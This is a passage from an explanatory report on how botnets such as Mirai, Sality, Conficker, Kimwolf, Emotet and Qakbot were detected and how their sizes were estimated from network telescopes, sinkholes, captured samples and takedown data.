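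A telescope alone could not have told these botnets apart while they used the same scanning code, because their probes carried the same fingerprint. This makes 600,000 a poor guide to how large one botnet can grow. The shared fingerprint also made later botnets easier to recognize once the first had been identified. A new operator who reused the code in October could be identified as running Mirai from a single packet, even with only ten bots, whereas the original operators had two months in which they could not be identified this way.

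Researchers can estimate how many bots remain from telescope traffic if they know how fast the bots scan. In September 2017 Ullrich found that an average internet address received a Mirai-type probe about every ten minutes. A device scanning 200 addresses a second would take about 200 days to cover the relevant address space, so about 30,000 of them would produce that traffic. He thought this estimate was too low, because many infected devices could not keep up with their own scans, and settled on more than 100,000. At five probes a second, it would take over a million devices to produce the same traffic. Because the number of probes depends on both the number of bots and their speed, a sensor has to count separate sources to distinguish a few fast bots from many slow ones.

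Recognition did not lead to a quick clean-up. Ullrich estimated that about a third of infected systems belonged to a group that halved in size only every 150 days. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues analysed network telescope data running to May 2020 and found that Mirai-like malware was still among the dominant families on IoT devices.

### Code Red, Slammer and early warning

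Earlier worms spread faster than Mirai, and their scanning was more conspicuous. Code Red, which infected about 360,000 web servers in 2001, doubled every 37 minutes in its early phase. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds and infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003).

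All of Slammer fitted into a single packet of about 400 bytes, so each probe was also an attempt at infection. An infected server sent about 1.5 megabytes a second, or about 3,700 probes. Antonakakis and colleagues put this at some 6,000 times the rate of a typical Mirai bot. A telescope the size of Merit's would have received about four probes a second from a single infected server.

Slammer was easy to notice even without a network telescope. It put so much load on the networks it infected that their owners had to deal with it, as Ullrich points out, while a camera infected with Mirai usually kept working. But neither Code Red nor Slammer was designed to stay hidden, and both spread quickly through a limited supply of vulnerable machines. Discovering Slammer at almost any size would have left defenders minutes at most to respond.

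After those two outbreaks, researchers tried to design telescopes that would raise an alarm automatically. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, proposed looking for a trend in the scanning traffic rather than a high volume. Early on, a worm multiplies by about the same factor in each interval, so the number of probes reaching a telescope should too. Misconfigured machines and one-off attacks can cause large spikes in traffic, but that traffic rarely grows at a steady rate for long.

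Their system used a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate with each new, noisy measurement, to estimate how fast the supposed worm was growing. If there was no worm, the estimate fluctuated around zero. The system raised an alarm when the estimate settled at a positive value.

In simulations of Code Red and Slammer, it detected the worm when 1% to 2% of vulnerable machines had been infected. With the populations above, that is 3,600 to 7,200 machines for Code Red and 750 to 1,500 for Slammer. Mirai had infected far more devices by the time anyone recognised it. However, the Code Red and Slammer figures come from simulations and give the point at which the system raises an alarm about an unknown worm, which an analyst would still have to investigate.

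An alarm raised when a worm has infected 1% of its eventual victims gives defenders much more time if the worm spreads slowly. At their initial growth rates, Code Red would have needed about four hours to go from 1% of its victims to all of them, and Slammer about a minute. But both slowed as they ran short of new victims, and Slammer also ran short of bandwidth, so defenders would have had somewhat longer.

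It is unclear how well the filter would have worked on Mirai. The filter is designed to detect steady exponential growth, but hundreds of Mirai bots appeared suddenly, their number rose tenfold in ten minutes, and growth then slowed sharply. The period when Mirai doubled every 75 minutes was probably a better match. An operator who knew about such a system could also try to evade it by infecting devices in irregular batches or capping the number of new victims each day.

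### The Sality scan of 2011

Bots can also scan so slowly that no individual source looks suspicious, even when the scan as a whole is very large. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet of Windows computers, did this in 2011. *Analysis of a "/0" Stealth Scan from a Botnet* (Dainotti, King and colleagues, 2012) describes a 12-day scan that appears to have covered the entire IPv4 address space. The bots were looking for internet phone servers, probably so that the operator could later break into accounts on them. Unlike Mirai's scanning, this scan was ordered by the operator and did not directly recruit new bots.

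UCSD's telescope received about 20 million probes from 2,954,108 addresses between 31 January and 12 February. More than a third of them sent it only one probe. The average source reached about seven of the telescope's addresses. Since the telescope covered one address in 256, that source probably sent around 1,750 probes worldwide. A Mirai bot sending five probes a second would send that many in six minutes.

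Address churn must account for some of the 3 million sources, and there could have been far fewer computers. The telescope never saw more than 160,264 addresses in one hour. But even if each computer had used ten addresses, it would have sent only about 17,500 probes in 12 days, which a slow Mirai bot would send in an hour.

The order in which Sality tried addresses also helped to hide its scan. An internet address consists of four numbers, and the first is usually the best indication of whose network it belongs to. A simple scan counts upwards from the last number, so it sweeps through one network at a time, which the network's owner can easily notice. Sality increased the first number instead, so after an address beginning with 60 it tried the otherwise identical address beginning with 61. It returned to addresses beginning with 60 only after going through the other first numbers.

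A network with 256 addresses received about 34 probes a day during the busiest phase, most likely from 34 different sources. Dainotti and colleagues thought an automated intrusion detector would be very unlikely to pick this up. A rule that blocks any source after, say, ten probes would never have triggered.

Botnets whose bots coordinate badly can be visible at far smaller sizes than Sality, which divided its scanning among up to three million sources with little overlap. Dainotti and colleagues cite work by Li, Goyal, Chen and Paxson, who identified 203 botnet scans in 2006 and 2007 by watching only 2,560 addresses. Li and colleagues estimated that the botnets responsible had between 200 and 3,700 bots. In those botnets, many bots independently scanned the same limited range, so a sensor inside it received a burst of similar probes from many sources.

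The large telescope did record enough to reconstruct the scan. Every probe contained a request to register a made-up user on a phone server, and an unusual combination of details distinguished these requests from other traffic. As with Mirai, a captured program explained the traffic. The security company Symantec had already found the program while monitoring Sality, and the researchers confirmed that its requests matched those in their data.

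Egypt's internet shutdown during the uprising of early 2011 provided a test of whether the bots were acting on orders. Most of the country was cut off, but some machines could still send packets without receiving any. Probes from computers infected with Conficker, which scanned without waiting for instructions, continued to reach the telescope. No Sality probes arrived from Egypt until its connections came back on 2 February, which is consistent with each Sality bot having to receive instructions before it could scan.

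DShield, which pools reports from many small sensors, also recorded the scan. The daily number of sources probing the relevant service rose almost tenfold in the first days of February. Yet Dainotti and colleagues knew of no public report of the scan before their own paper, which appeared 21 months later. Researchers already knew that Sality existed, so this was a hidden operation by a known botnet rather than an unknown botnet of three million. But the scanning would have done little to reveal a new botnet that scanned the same way, and Dainotti and colleagues suspected that many other large scans had gone unnoticed.

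## Detection through traffic to command servers: Conficker and Kimwolf

A bot that never scans still has to receive orders. The operator usually cannot connect to it, because home and office routers drop unexpected incoming connections, so the bot connects to a command server instead. It has to do this repeatedly, because new orders could be ready at any time. If the malware contained the server's IP address, one complaint to the hosting company might cut off every bot. A domain name is safer for the operator, who can point it at a new server within minutes.

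A domain name also exposes the botnet in two ways. First, the bot has to look the name up in DNS before it calls, so whoever runs the DNS server that answers can see the request. Second, the operator depends on the registry, the organisation that keeps the records for an ending such as .com. If defenders register the name first, or persuade the registry to hand it over, they can point it at a sinkhole, a server of their own that logs each caller's address, the time and whatever the bot sends.

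### Conficker's first ten days

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a Windows flaw that let attackers run code on a machine over the network without a password. It warned that someone might write a worm to exploit the flaw. Attack code was already on sale. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, by Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, mentions a package that Chinese hackers reportedly sold for $37.80.

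People were therefore watching for the worm before it appeared. Aben (2009) reports in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* that the telescope began recording probes of the relevant port on the day of the patch. CAIDA, the research group that analyses the telescope's data, saw no sign of a worm for at least four weeks. At 01:44 UTC on 21 November, the telescope received what Aben thinks was Conficker's first probe. It had never recorded more than 3,222 addresses scanning that port in an hour before then, but it recorded 114,911 between 17:00 and 18:00 UTC that day.

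PC World reported the outbreak on 22 November, and Microsoft issued a new alert urging people to patch. Recognition took a day or two, by which time more than 100,000 addresses were scanning. The exact hour of recognition makes little difference to the size, because the telescope's busiest hour in the rest of 2008, leaving aside a new version released at the end of December, had only 27% more addresses than the first afternoon (145,586, on 1 December). By this measure, Conficker A, as the first version became known, had nearly stopped growing before anyone published a report on it.

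The first size estimate also came on 1 December, ten days after the release. Ivan Macalintal of the antivirus firm Trend Micro told Computerworld (*New Windows worm builds massive botnet*) that "500,000 is a ball park figure" and that criminals were using the worm to build a new botnet. SC Magazine gives the unit as "unique hosts", but neither article explains how Trend Micro counted them. The estimate is more than three times the telescope's count for its busiest hour that day. The gap would be unsurprising if Trend Micro counted machines over several days, since many computers are off at any given hour.

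Conficker was detected through its scanning. The bots started looking for the operator's domains only on 26 November, when the worm was already public knowledge, and the code delayed a separate download, of a fake antivirus program from a fixed website, until after 1 December. Command traffic later let researchers count the bots and try to stop the operator from reaching them.

### Domain names computed from the date

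Like Torpig, Conficker computed its domain names from the date. Each bot got the date from a popular website, such as Google or Baidu, and used it to start a random-number generator. The generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, so all the bots generated the same 250 names each day. The names had between 5 and 11 letters and an ending such as .com or .info. Conficker A tried the list every three hours. The operator could reach the bots by registering any one of the 250 names, and blocking that name would not stop the operator the next day, when the list changed.

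Conficker B came out on 29 December 2008 with its own daily list of 250 domain names. It could also spread through USB sticks and by guessing passwords on office networks.

Porras and colleagues at the research institute SRI International computed Conficker's domain names for several months ahead, registered some of them and logged the requests that arrived. Conficker A's requests contained the text "aq=7", unlike Conficker B's, so the researchers could tell the two versions apart. On 27 December, two days before B's release, they logged two requests in B's format, from Kyiv and Buenos Aires. Both went to a domain from A's list, which B never used. The researchers suspected that the malware's developers were testing the new version.

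Researchers who owned one of Conficker's domains could use it as a sinkhole to count the bots, but they could not use it to uninstall the worm. Conficker would run a downloaded program only if it carried a digital signature made with the operator's private key.

DNS traffic could also reveal a single infected computer. SRI deliberately infected a machine and recorded a burst of about 500 lookups every three hours. The machine looked up each name on the list twice, because Windows retried every failed lookup with a local domain suffix. Few ordinary programs look up hundreds of names that do not exist, so a company could probably have found its own infected machines without knowing anything about Conficker, though not that they belonged to a botnet of millions.

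### Nine million or three million

The most widely reported size for Conficker came from the Finnish antivirus firm F-Secure, which called the worm Downadup. On 16 January 2009, *Calculating the Size of the Downadup Outbreak* (Toni, 2009) reported that infections had risen from 2.4 million to over 8.9 million in four days. F-Secure's sinkhole received requests from only about 350,000 addresses a day, but each request included a counter that the worm increased by one whenever it infected another machine. F-Secure calculated the total by adding up the highest counter value for each combination of address and browser description.

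Readers of the company's blog were sceptical, and one suggested that the worm's author might have rigged the counter to impress spammers. The press was less cautious. Warner (2009) collected headlines whose figures rose from 2.5 million on 15 January to 10 million on 19 January, and traced nearly all the coverage to F-Secure.

The counter turned out to be unreliable, though apparently nobody had rigged it. Conficker could infect the same machine repeatedly, and the counter probably went up each time. In SRI's data, Conficker A's counters for just seven countries add up to about 120 million, from 2.4 million addresses. Chile accounts for almost 69 million of that total, from 174,000 addresses.

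By late January, SRI's sinkhole had logged 4.7 million addresses for Conficker A and 6.7 million for B. Porras and colleagues attributed much of the continuing rise to address churn, so they relied on counts over shorter periods. Conficker A was steady at about 500,000 addresses a day, and B had two or three times as many. They estimated live populations of under 1 million for A and under 3 million for B, and concluded that the press figures were probably too high. On 23 January, Sean (2009) of F-Secure acknowledged in *Where is Downadup?* that repeated infections might be inflating the company's estimate.

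Aben's data allow a rough independent check. On 25 January a sinkhole logged 1.51 million addresses and the telescope saw 1.27 million scanning, but only 580,722 appeared on both lists. The sinkhole had therefore caught about 46% of the addresses that the telescope saw. If it caught the same share of all infected addresses, the total that day was

$$\frac{1.51\text{ million}}{0.46}\approx 3.3\text{ million}$$

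Ecologists use this method to estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and then catching a second batch. It assumes that appearing on one list makes an address no more or less likely to appear on the other. That is doubtful here because a company proxy can send a bot's web requests and its scans out through different addresses, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Some scanners on the telescope's list were not Conficker, which also makes the estimate too high. Even so, the estimate is close to SRI's and far below nine million.

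### Keeping the operator out

In late 2008, the security firm FireEye bulk-registered the future domains of Srizbi, a large spam botnet. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, until the cost became too high. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, describes how defenders tried to avoid the same problem with Conficker.

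By January 2009 the two versions of Conficker were together generating 500 domain names a day, and several researchers were buying the names one at a time. Late that month Microsoft asked Neustar, the registry for .biz, for help. Neustar then asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, to waive its registration fees. ICANN said it had never received such a request before, but agreed. Registries, researchers and officials met in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, and the Conficker Working Group announced its formation on 12 February. By that day it had registered every name that Conficker would generate over the next ten days. The names pointed to six sinkhole servers, and Georgia Tech stored the data.

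The operator responded with Conficker C, which researchers identified in late February. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. ICANN had to find someone to contact in each country, and some registries said they needed a court order or that local law forbade what ICANN was asking.

Each bot would try only 500 of the 50,000 names. If bots choose at random, one name in the operator's hands reaches 1% of them in a day. The share that $k$ names reach is

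$$1-0.99^k$$

With 69 domain names, the operator could reach half the botnet in a day. The defenders could therefore miss a few names without letting the operator reach many bots, but blocking 99.8% of the 50,000 names would still have left 100, enough to reach 63% of the bots. Conficker C bots could also pass updates directly to one another, so the operator could update them without using the list at all. Some of the defenders thought the list was so long mainly to waste their time.

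Some bots upgraded to Conficker C on 5 March, and more followed after the Working Group failed to register two domain names, one on 10 March and one on 17 March. Nearly a million machines upgraded in all. In April many of them received a further version, which installed a spam program and tried to sell their owners fake antivirus software. This was the operator's worst known use of Conficker, and the Working Group regards keeping control of the rest of the bots as its main success.

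A sinkhole stops bots from receiving commands but leaves the malware running, and Conficker could spread without commands. The Rendon Group estimates that 5 to 13 million computers had version A or B a year after the outbreak, behind about 6 million addresses. The Working Group's rule was that the real number lay between 25% and 75% of the figure it displayed, which for 6 million addresses gives 1.5 to 4.5 million machines. The two ranges are hard to reconcile, but by either estimate the botnet was at least as large as it had been in January. The Working Group's members said their biggest failure was not cleaning up infected machines.

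Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured the clean-up of Conficker using sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. They averaged the number of addresses seen per hour, to limit the effect of address churn, and fitted a curve to each of 62 countries. Most national outbreaks peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the worm was recognised. The median decline after the peak was 37% a year, which halves a botnet in about 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the logs ended.

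Several countries had set up national centres to help people remove malware, but Asghari and colleagues found no effect on Conficker. Internet providers may have considered Conficker harmless because it no longer had an operator. The infections were still a warning sign, because 15% of the addresses in the sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a more recent botnet, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole.

Conficker stayed on around a million or more machines for almost six years after everyone in the field knew about it. Its size after November 2008 is evidence of how hard clean-up is, but not of how large a worm can grow undetected.

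### Kimwolf's hidden growth

Kimwolf, a botnet of Android TV boxes, grew for about eleven weeks before the first clear evidence that anyone outside had identified it. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* dates the botnet's activity from early August 2025. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, lists a sample from 2 September as the earliest it found.

Kimwolf spread through residential proxies. Many cheap TV boxes come with a proxy program and a debugging service that accepts commands without a password. A home router normally shields that service from the internet. Kimwolf's operators got around the router by asking the proxy to connect to 0.0.0.0, which a device treats as its own address. The proxy then connected to the box it was running on, and the operators could install their malware through the debugging service. Synthient examined the pool of one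 large proxy provider, IPIDEA, and found that 67% of the Android devices were vulnerable, with about 6 million vulnerable IP addresses.

This process doesn't require probing unused addresses, so a network telescope would not detect it. Proxy companies were better placed to do so. Synthient says a device that joined an exposed pool could be infected within minutes, and that Kimwolf's domains were often the most frequent destination in the proxy traffic it monitored. But Synthient noticed the increase through its decoys only on 12 November, and first captured the infection code on 1 December.

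Briefly's *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* reports that in September, Lumen's Black Lotus Labs had already found a server connected with one of Kimwolf's domains while studying another botnet, Aisuru. In early October, Kimwolf's operators were selling access to their bots as proxies on the chat service Discord.

On 24 October a partner sent the Chinese security laboratory QiAnXin XLab a sample of the malware. The laboratory's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that the sample's command domain was then second in Cloudflare's public ranking of internet domains and was first a week later, ahead of Google.

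Kimwolf's attempt to hide its DNS traffic may have helped put its domain in Cloudflare's public ranking. The bots encrypted their lookups, so a household's internet provider could not read them, and sent them to the large public DNS services run by Google and Cloudflare. Those services have to read a lookup to answer it, so Kimwolf hid the domain from thousands of small internet providers but revealed it to two companies that see far more traffic.

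The ranking is a poor measure of the botnet's size, however, because a smaller botnet that sent enough lookups could have reached the same position. On 5 November Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Cloudflare had removed the names from its list, and that Cloudflare's chief executive thought the operators were deliberately inflating the ranking while attacking the company's DNS service.

### How XLab counted 1.8 million

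At the start of December, QiAnXin XLab registered one of Kimwolf's command domains before the operators did. The researchers could count the bots that connected but couldn't give them orders because, as with Conficker, the bots obeyed only a server that could produce a valid digital signature. They counted only connections that followed Kimwolf's own protocol, which excluded most crawlers and curious outsiders.

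The sinkhole recorded 1.36 million addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and about 1.5 million on 5 December. Over the three days, it recorded 2.7 million different addresses. The count was highest on 4 December because someone else had taken down another of the command domains that day, and bots that could no longer reach it connected to XLab's instead.

XLab acknowledged that addresses are not devices but still estimated that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices. It reasoned that it controlled only some of the command domains, that different versions of the malware used different domains, and that many TV boxes are switched off for part of the day. All of this is true and would make the count too low, but address churn would make it too high. If addresses changed as often as they did for Torpig, 1.83 million addresses in a day would represent about 1.2 million machines.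 XLab's estimate would then be right only if the sinkhole had missed at least another 600,000, which is plausible given how many bots appeared when a single rival domain went down.

The operators soon moved their bots to new domains, and XLab's count fell to about 200,000 a day, although the botnet had not shrunk. In a report published on 2 January 2026, Synthient put the botnet at more than 2 million devices and about 12 million addresses a week, but did not explain how it estimated the number of devices.

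| Date | Event | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | First activity, according to Synthient | None |
| 24 October 2025 | XLab receives a sample | None |
| 23 November 2025 | Large attack in which Kimwolf took part | 450,000 addresses |
| 4 December 2025 | Busiest day at XLab's sinkhole | 1.83 million addresses |
| December 2025 | XLab's report | Over 1.8 million devices |
| 2 January 2026 | Synthient's report | Over 2 million devices |
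| 19 March 2026 | Takedown of four botnets, including Kimwolf | Over 3 million devices in all four |

The most important number, Kimwolf's size when XLab received the sample on 24 October, is missing. It was probably well below 2 million, because Synthient obtained a screenshot of the operators' dashboard in early November and refers to massive growth over two months. Several hundred thousand is a reasonable guess based on the 450,000 addresses in the attack a month after XLab received the sample, though some of those addresses may have belonged to other botnets.

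### Why Kimwolf passed for Aisuru

Much of the evidence of Kimwolf was public in the autumn of 2025, but people took it for evidence of Aisuru, a Mirai-descended botnet of routers and other home devices that researchers had known about since August 2024. When Kimwolf's domains climbed Cloudflare's ranking, Krebs on Security described them as Aisuru's.

In September 2025 Cloudflare measured an attack at 29.7 terabits per second, a record at the time, and attributed it to Aisuru. The target of such an attack can see which addresses are sending traffic, but not which malware is running on the devices. QiAnXin XLab thinks Kimwolf contributed to many of the attacks that Cloudflare attributed to Aisuru and may have led some of them. XLab had better evidence of Kimwolf's role in two later attacks, on 23 November and 9 December, because it was tracking Kimwolf's commands and could compare them with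 what the targets recorded.

Estimates of Aisuru's size probably included some of Kimwolf's devices. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet*, which covers late September to early November, estimates about 500,000 machines. On 28 October, Krebs on Security (2025) estimated at least 700,000 and reported that the operators had overhauled the botnet to rent it out as proxies. A later Cloudflare report raised the estimate to between 1 and 4 million, according to Verma (2025), in *Cloudflare Q3 2025 DDoS Report Shows Aisuru Botnet Pushing Attacks to Record*. The wide range suggests that Cloudflare was unsure what it was counting. The overhauled botnet also resembles Kimwolf, since 96.5% of the orders that XLab recorded for Kimwolf were for proxy traffic.

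The confusion was understandable because the same people apparently ran both. From September to November, the two spread through the same scripts and often ran on the same devices. A file XLab captured on 25 October was named aisuru.apk but contained Kimwolf. In late November, XLab found versions of both signed with the same certificate, issued to a "John Dinglebert Dinglenut VIII VanSack Smith", and on 8 December it found a script that installed the two together.

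Aisuru and Kimwolf may have been one botnet with two kinds of malware, if a botnet is a set of bots under common control. Unit 42 describes them in roughly this way. On that view, defenders recognized the botnet in August 2024, a year before the first TV box joined, but missed that a known operator had found a way into a new and much larger group of devices. This was a serious miss because advice about securing routers and cameras would not have protected TV boxes.

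Secrecy among defenders accounts for some of the remaining delay. XLab had recognised a very large new botnet by late October but did not publish until mid-December, in what The Hacker News (2026) calls the first public account of Kimwolf. Others evidently knew of the botnet too, since unidentified parties took down its command domains at least three times in December. XLab said it was publishing to break the "intelligence silence". It still could not explain how the malware spread, which became public only with Synthient's report in January.

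### The takedown of March 2026

Synthient warned eleven proxy providers on 17 December, and IPIDEA fixed the vulnerability on 28 December. Publishing the method slowed Kimwolf somewhat, according to Krebs on Security (2026), but other operators copied the method and began competing for the same devices.

On 19 March 2026 American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the alleged operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the four together had infected more than 3 million devices. It gives no separate figures, so Kimwolf's size at takedown is unknown. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* reports that Tom Scholl of Amazon Web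 Services, which assisted the operation, called Kimwolf the largest DDoS botnet ever detected.

Kimwolf also issued few attack commands for its size. Court documents attribute more than 200,000 to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 to Mossad. Kimwolf's share was about 8%, although it probably had more devices than the other three combined. XLab counted far more, 1.7 billion Kimwolf commands in three days in November, but a single order can list many targets and XLab may have counted each one separately. XLab also thought that burst might have been purely for show. For most of its life, Kimwolf gave its victims far less reason to look for it than a botnet of its size could have.

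The operators had meanwhile made their command system harder to take over. From 12 December, their bots could find the command server through the Ethereum Name Service, which stores names on a blockchain, where no registry can reassign them. In February, Unit 42 found a newer version that could also fall back on Tor, a network that hides a server's location. Defenders cannot sinkhole a blockchain name as they did Conficker's domains, but they may still be able to find the bots, because a TV box has little reason to contact an Ethereum service. Unit 42 recommends looking for this traffic.

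## Detection through captured malware: Emotet, Qakbot and Sality

Mirai and Kimwolf both became recognisable once someone outside the operation had a working copy of the malware. Copies are much easier to obtain when a botnet spreads by email or inside ordinary files, because the operator has to send the malware, or a link to it, to every intended victim, and some of those emails go to antivirus companies.

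An operator can do little about this. Security firms filter incoming mail for their customers, and many also run spam traps, which are email addresses that belong to nobody and exist only to collect junk. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the operator's emails reach someone who will keep the malware and examine it, and a fraction $r$ infect a computer. The operator sends $1/q$ emails on average before an analyst gets a copy, so the average number of computers infected by then is about

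$$\frac{r}{q}$$

As a hypothetical example, if one email in 10,000 infects a computer and one in 100,000 reaches an analyst, the botnet will have about ten members when the analyst first sees it. If one in 1,000 reaches an analyst, the analyst will usually have a copy before the botnet has any members. The formula does not depend on the speed of the campaign, so an operator who sends fewer emails a day delays detection but does not get a larger botnet before it happens. Choosing recipients carefully would help more, since it could both raise the infection rate $r$ and lower $q$, the chance that an email reaches an analyst.

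An analyst who has a copy still has to recognise it as something new. Analysts sort malware into families, groups of programs that share code, and operators keep altering their files so that the copies don't match. Sality, the Windows botnet behind the slow scan of 2011, took this furthest. It hid inside other programs and changed its own appearance as it spread. But every Sality bot had to carry the operator's public key, which it used to check that new software came from the operator. *Peer Pressure* (2026), by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped take Sality down, includes detection rules that search the memory of running programs for that key.

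Analysts can learn much less about the size of the network from a captured sample. Emotet and Qakbot, which both spread mainly by email, had three tiers of command servers. Each copy of Emotet contained the addresses of dozens of first-tier servers, and each copy of Qakbot contained 10 to 20. Those servers only relayed encrypted messages to a second tier, which relayed them to a third, where the operators issued commands. An analyst could therefore identify the malware and block some of its relays without obtaining a list of the bots.

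### Emotet before anyone counted it

Trend Micro's *Exploring Emotet's Activities* says the company discovered Emotet in June 2014. Fjordan Allego, who analysed the malware for Trend Micro, described a spam message that the company itself had received. It told the reader to settle a debt and was in Portuguese, so it may have been meant for customers of Brazilian banks. Links labelled as an invoice and a settlement document led to files on Google Docs, and clicking on them downloaded Emotet.

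The early reports focus on what the malware did. SecurityWeek's *“Emotet” Banking Malware Steals Data Via Network Sniffing* explains that Emotet read bank details from a computer's outgoing traffic, whereas most banking malware added fake fields to the bank's web page. Apparently nobody estimated how many computers it had infected. The number was probably small if Trend Micro caught one of the first waves of spam, but there is no way to check.

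A count from June 2014 might not have been very informative anyway, because Emotet soon changed. *The Banking Trojan Emotet*, published on the antivirus firm Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, describes a new version that appeared that autumn. It could transfer money out of victims' accounts automatically, and it had separate modules, including one that sent spam and one that stole Outlook address books. Those two modules allowed each infected computer to help find new victims. By 2018 Emotet's main business was installing other criminals' malware.

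Trend Micro's later study shows that analysts could collect a lot of material without learning the size of the botnet. Between 1 June and 15 September 2018, the company gathered 8,528 web addresses that Emotet used, or about 80 new ones a day, along with 5,849 documents that installed it and 573 versions of the program itself. These totals reflect how hard the operators were working to get past filters, but any one of the 573 versions could have been running on a single computer or on 50,000.

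The earliest public count seems to date from late 2019, more than five years after Emotet's discovery. *Estimating Emotet's size and reach*, by the spam-tracking organisation Spamhaus, counted 120,764 addresses sending Emotet's emails in total and just over 18,000 on the busiest day. The count left out bots that the operators were not using for spam. Address churn must have inflated the total, so the daily peak is the more useful number. Spamhaus also found that the bots belonged to three groups, which researchers called epochs, and that the third was the smallest.

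### Emotet's 1.6 million computers

When police took Emotet down in January 2021, they gave the far larger figure of 1.6 million computers. The FBI agent Blair Newman (2021) explained this figure to a court in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*. Police outside the United States had gained access to some of Emotet's second- and third-tier servers, and the figure covers computers, identified by IP address, that had been in contact with those servers between 1 April 2020 and 22 January 2021. According to Newman, the computers were infected at some point in those ten months, and some infections may have begun earlier.

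More than 45,000 of the computers appeared to be in the United States. But a senior official said in the U.S. Department of Justice announcement that Emotet had infected "hundreds of thousands of computers throughout the United States". Both statements could be true if he meant the whole life of the malware, but the announcement did not give a period for his figure.

The takedown provides some evidence of how many bots were still active. Emotet updated itself regularly, and the police replaced the update on a captured server with their own file. This file changed the bot's encryption keys and list of servers so that the bot would contact the police instead of its operators. The file did not remove any other malware. To receive it, a computer only had to be switched on and reach the right server. Bots tried to contact their servers about every 15 minutes, so a computer had roughly 30 chances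 in a working day.

Between 26 January and 19 February, about 2,000 computers in the United States received the file, less than 5% of the 45,000 on the list. Some of the others may have been unable to reach the server that held the file, and Newman was asking for two more weeks to find them. But many had probably been cleaned or replaced months before, and other entries must have been second addresses for computers already on the list.

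If the same share of computers responded everywhere, Emotet had about 70,000 live bots worldwide at the end. This estimate is crude because American companies may have cleaned up faster than others. The true number could easily be two or three times higher, but that would still be far below 1.6 million.

### Emotet's return

Emotet came back about ten months later, and this time researchers were watching from the start. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022) dates its return to 14 November 2021. The operators restarted it through TrickBot, another botnet, which installed Emotet on computers it already controlled. According to teiss' *New Emotet botnet variant spreads to over 130000 computers worldwide*, the number of bots did not begin to rise significantly until January 2022.

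Researchers therefore knew about the new Emotet botnet for some weeks while it was still small. This is the best case of early recognition among the three botnets, but unfortunately no count survives from November. The new Emotet was also unusually easy to recognize, because analysts had seven years of samples to compare it with, and anyone who kept a computer infected with TrickBot for research could have received the new Emotet directly from its operators.

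Early recognition did not stop Emotet from growing. By 8 March 2022 Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 different bots in 179 countries since its return. The lab noted that Emotet had not yet regained its former scale, but it was comparing this count with the earlier total of 1.6 million, which was collected over a period more than twice as long.

### Qakbot's 700,000 computers

Qakbot is older than Emotet. Sophos' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* (2023) dates the operation to 2007, but Spamhaus' *Qakbot* (2023) gives 2008. It started as a program for stealing bank logins. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* summarises charges against Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian who allegedly developed the malware from 2008 and used it to build a botnet from 2019. On that account, the malware was known for about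 a decade before the botnet in the indictment existed. No estimate of the number of infected computers seems to survive from the early years.

By the time of the takedown, Qakbot was one of the most common kinds of malware in circulation. Spamhaus reports that in 2022 Qakbot accounted for one in four of the malware sites listed by URLhaus, a public database. Krebs on Security (2023) cites the security firm ReliaQuest, which found that Qakbot made up almost a third of the loaders (malware that installs other malware) it saw in the first half of 2023. Both figures are shares of what defenders caught, so they don't measure how many computers Qakbot had infected.

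In August 2023, the FBI announced that it had found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Official and press accounts give at least three different periods for the worldwide figure.

| Source | What it counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| FBI affidavit | About 700,000 computers with an active infection, identified by address | September 2022 to 15 June 2023 |
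| Krebs on Security | More than 700,000 machines | "The past year alone" |
| Shadowserver | Over 700,000 separate infections in the operators' own database | July 2019 to August 2023 |

The affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) is internally inconsistent about the period its victim count covers. Its introduction refers to about 700,000 victim computers "as of June 2023", which reads like the size of the botnet in that month, but a passage three pages later shows that the number covers more than nine months.

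The operators' database is harder to reconcile with the affidavit. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) describes four years of records that the FBI had copied. If both totals were complete counts of computers, Qakbot would have infected almost no computers before September 2022, yet the affidavit describes a ransomware attack through a Qakbot infection in June 2021. Perhaps the nine-month figure is too high because computers changed address, or perhaps the operators deleted old records. The Shadowserver Foundation also thinks that some entries in the database are not real victims but security researchers or sandboxes, the isolated test machines on which analysts run malware.

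### How many Qakbot bots were active

A botnet's live population depends on how quickly computers join and how long they stay. If computers join at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a day and remain active for $W$ days on average, it is

$$L=\lambda W$$

If all 700,000 computers joined during the 288 days covered by the affidavit, an average of about 2,400 joined each day. If each stayed active for a week, about 17,000 would have been active at any time. If each stayed active for a month, about 73,000 would have been.

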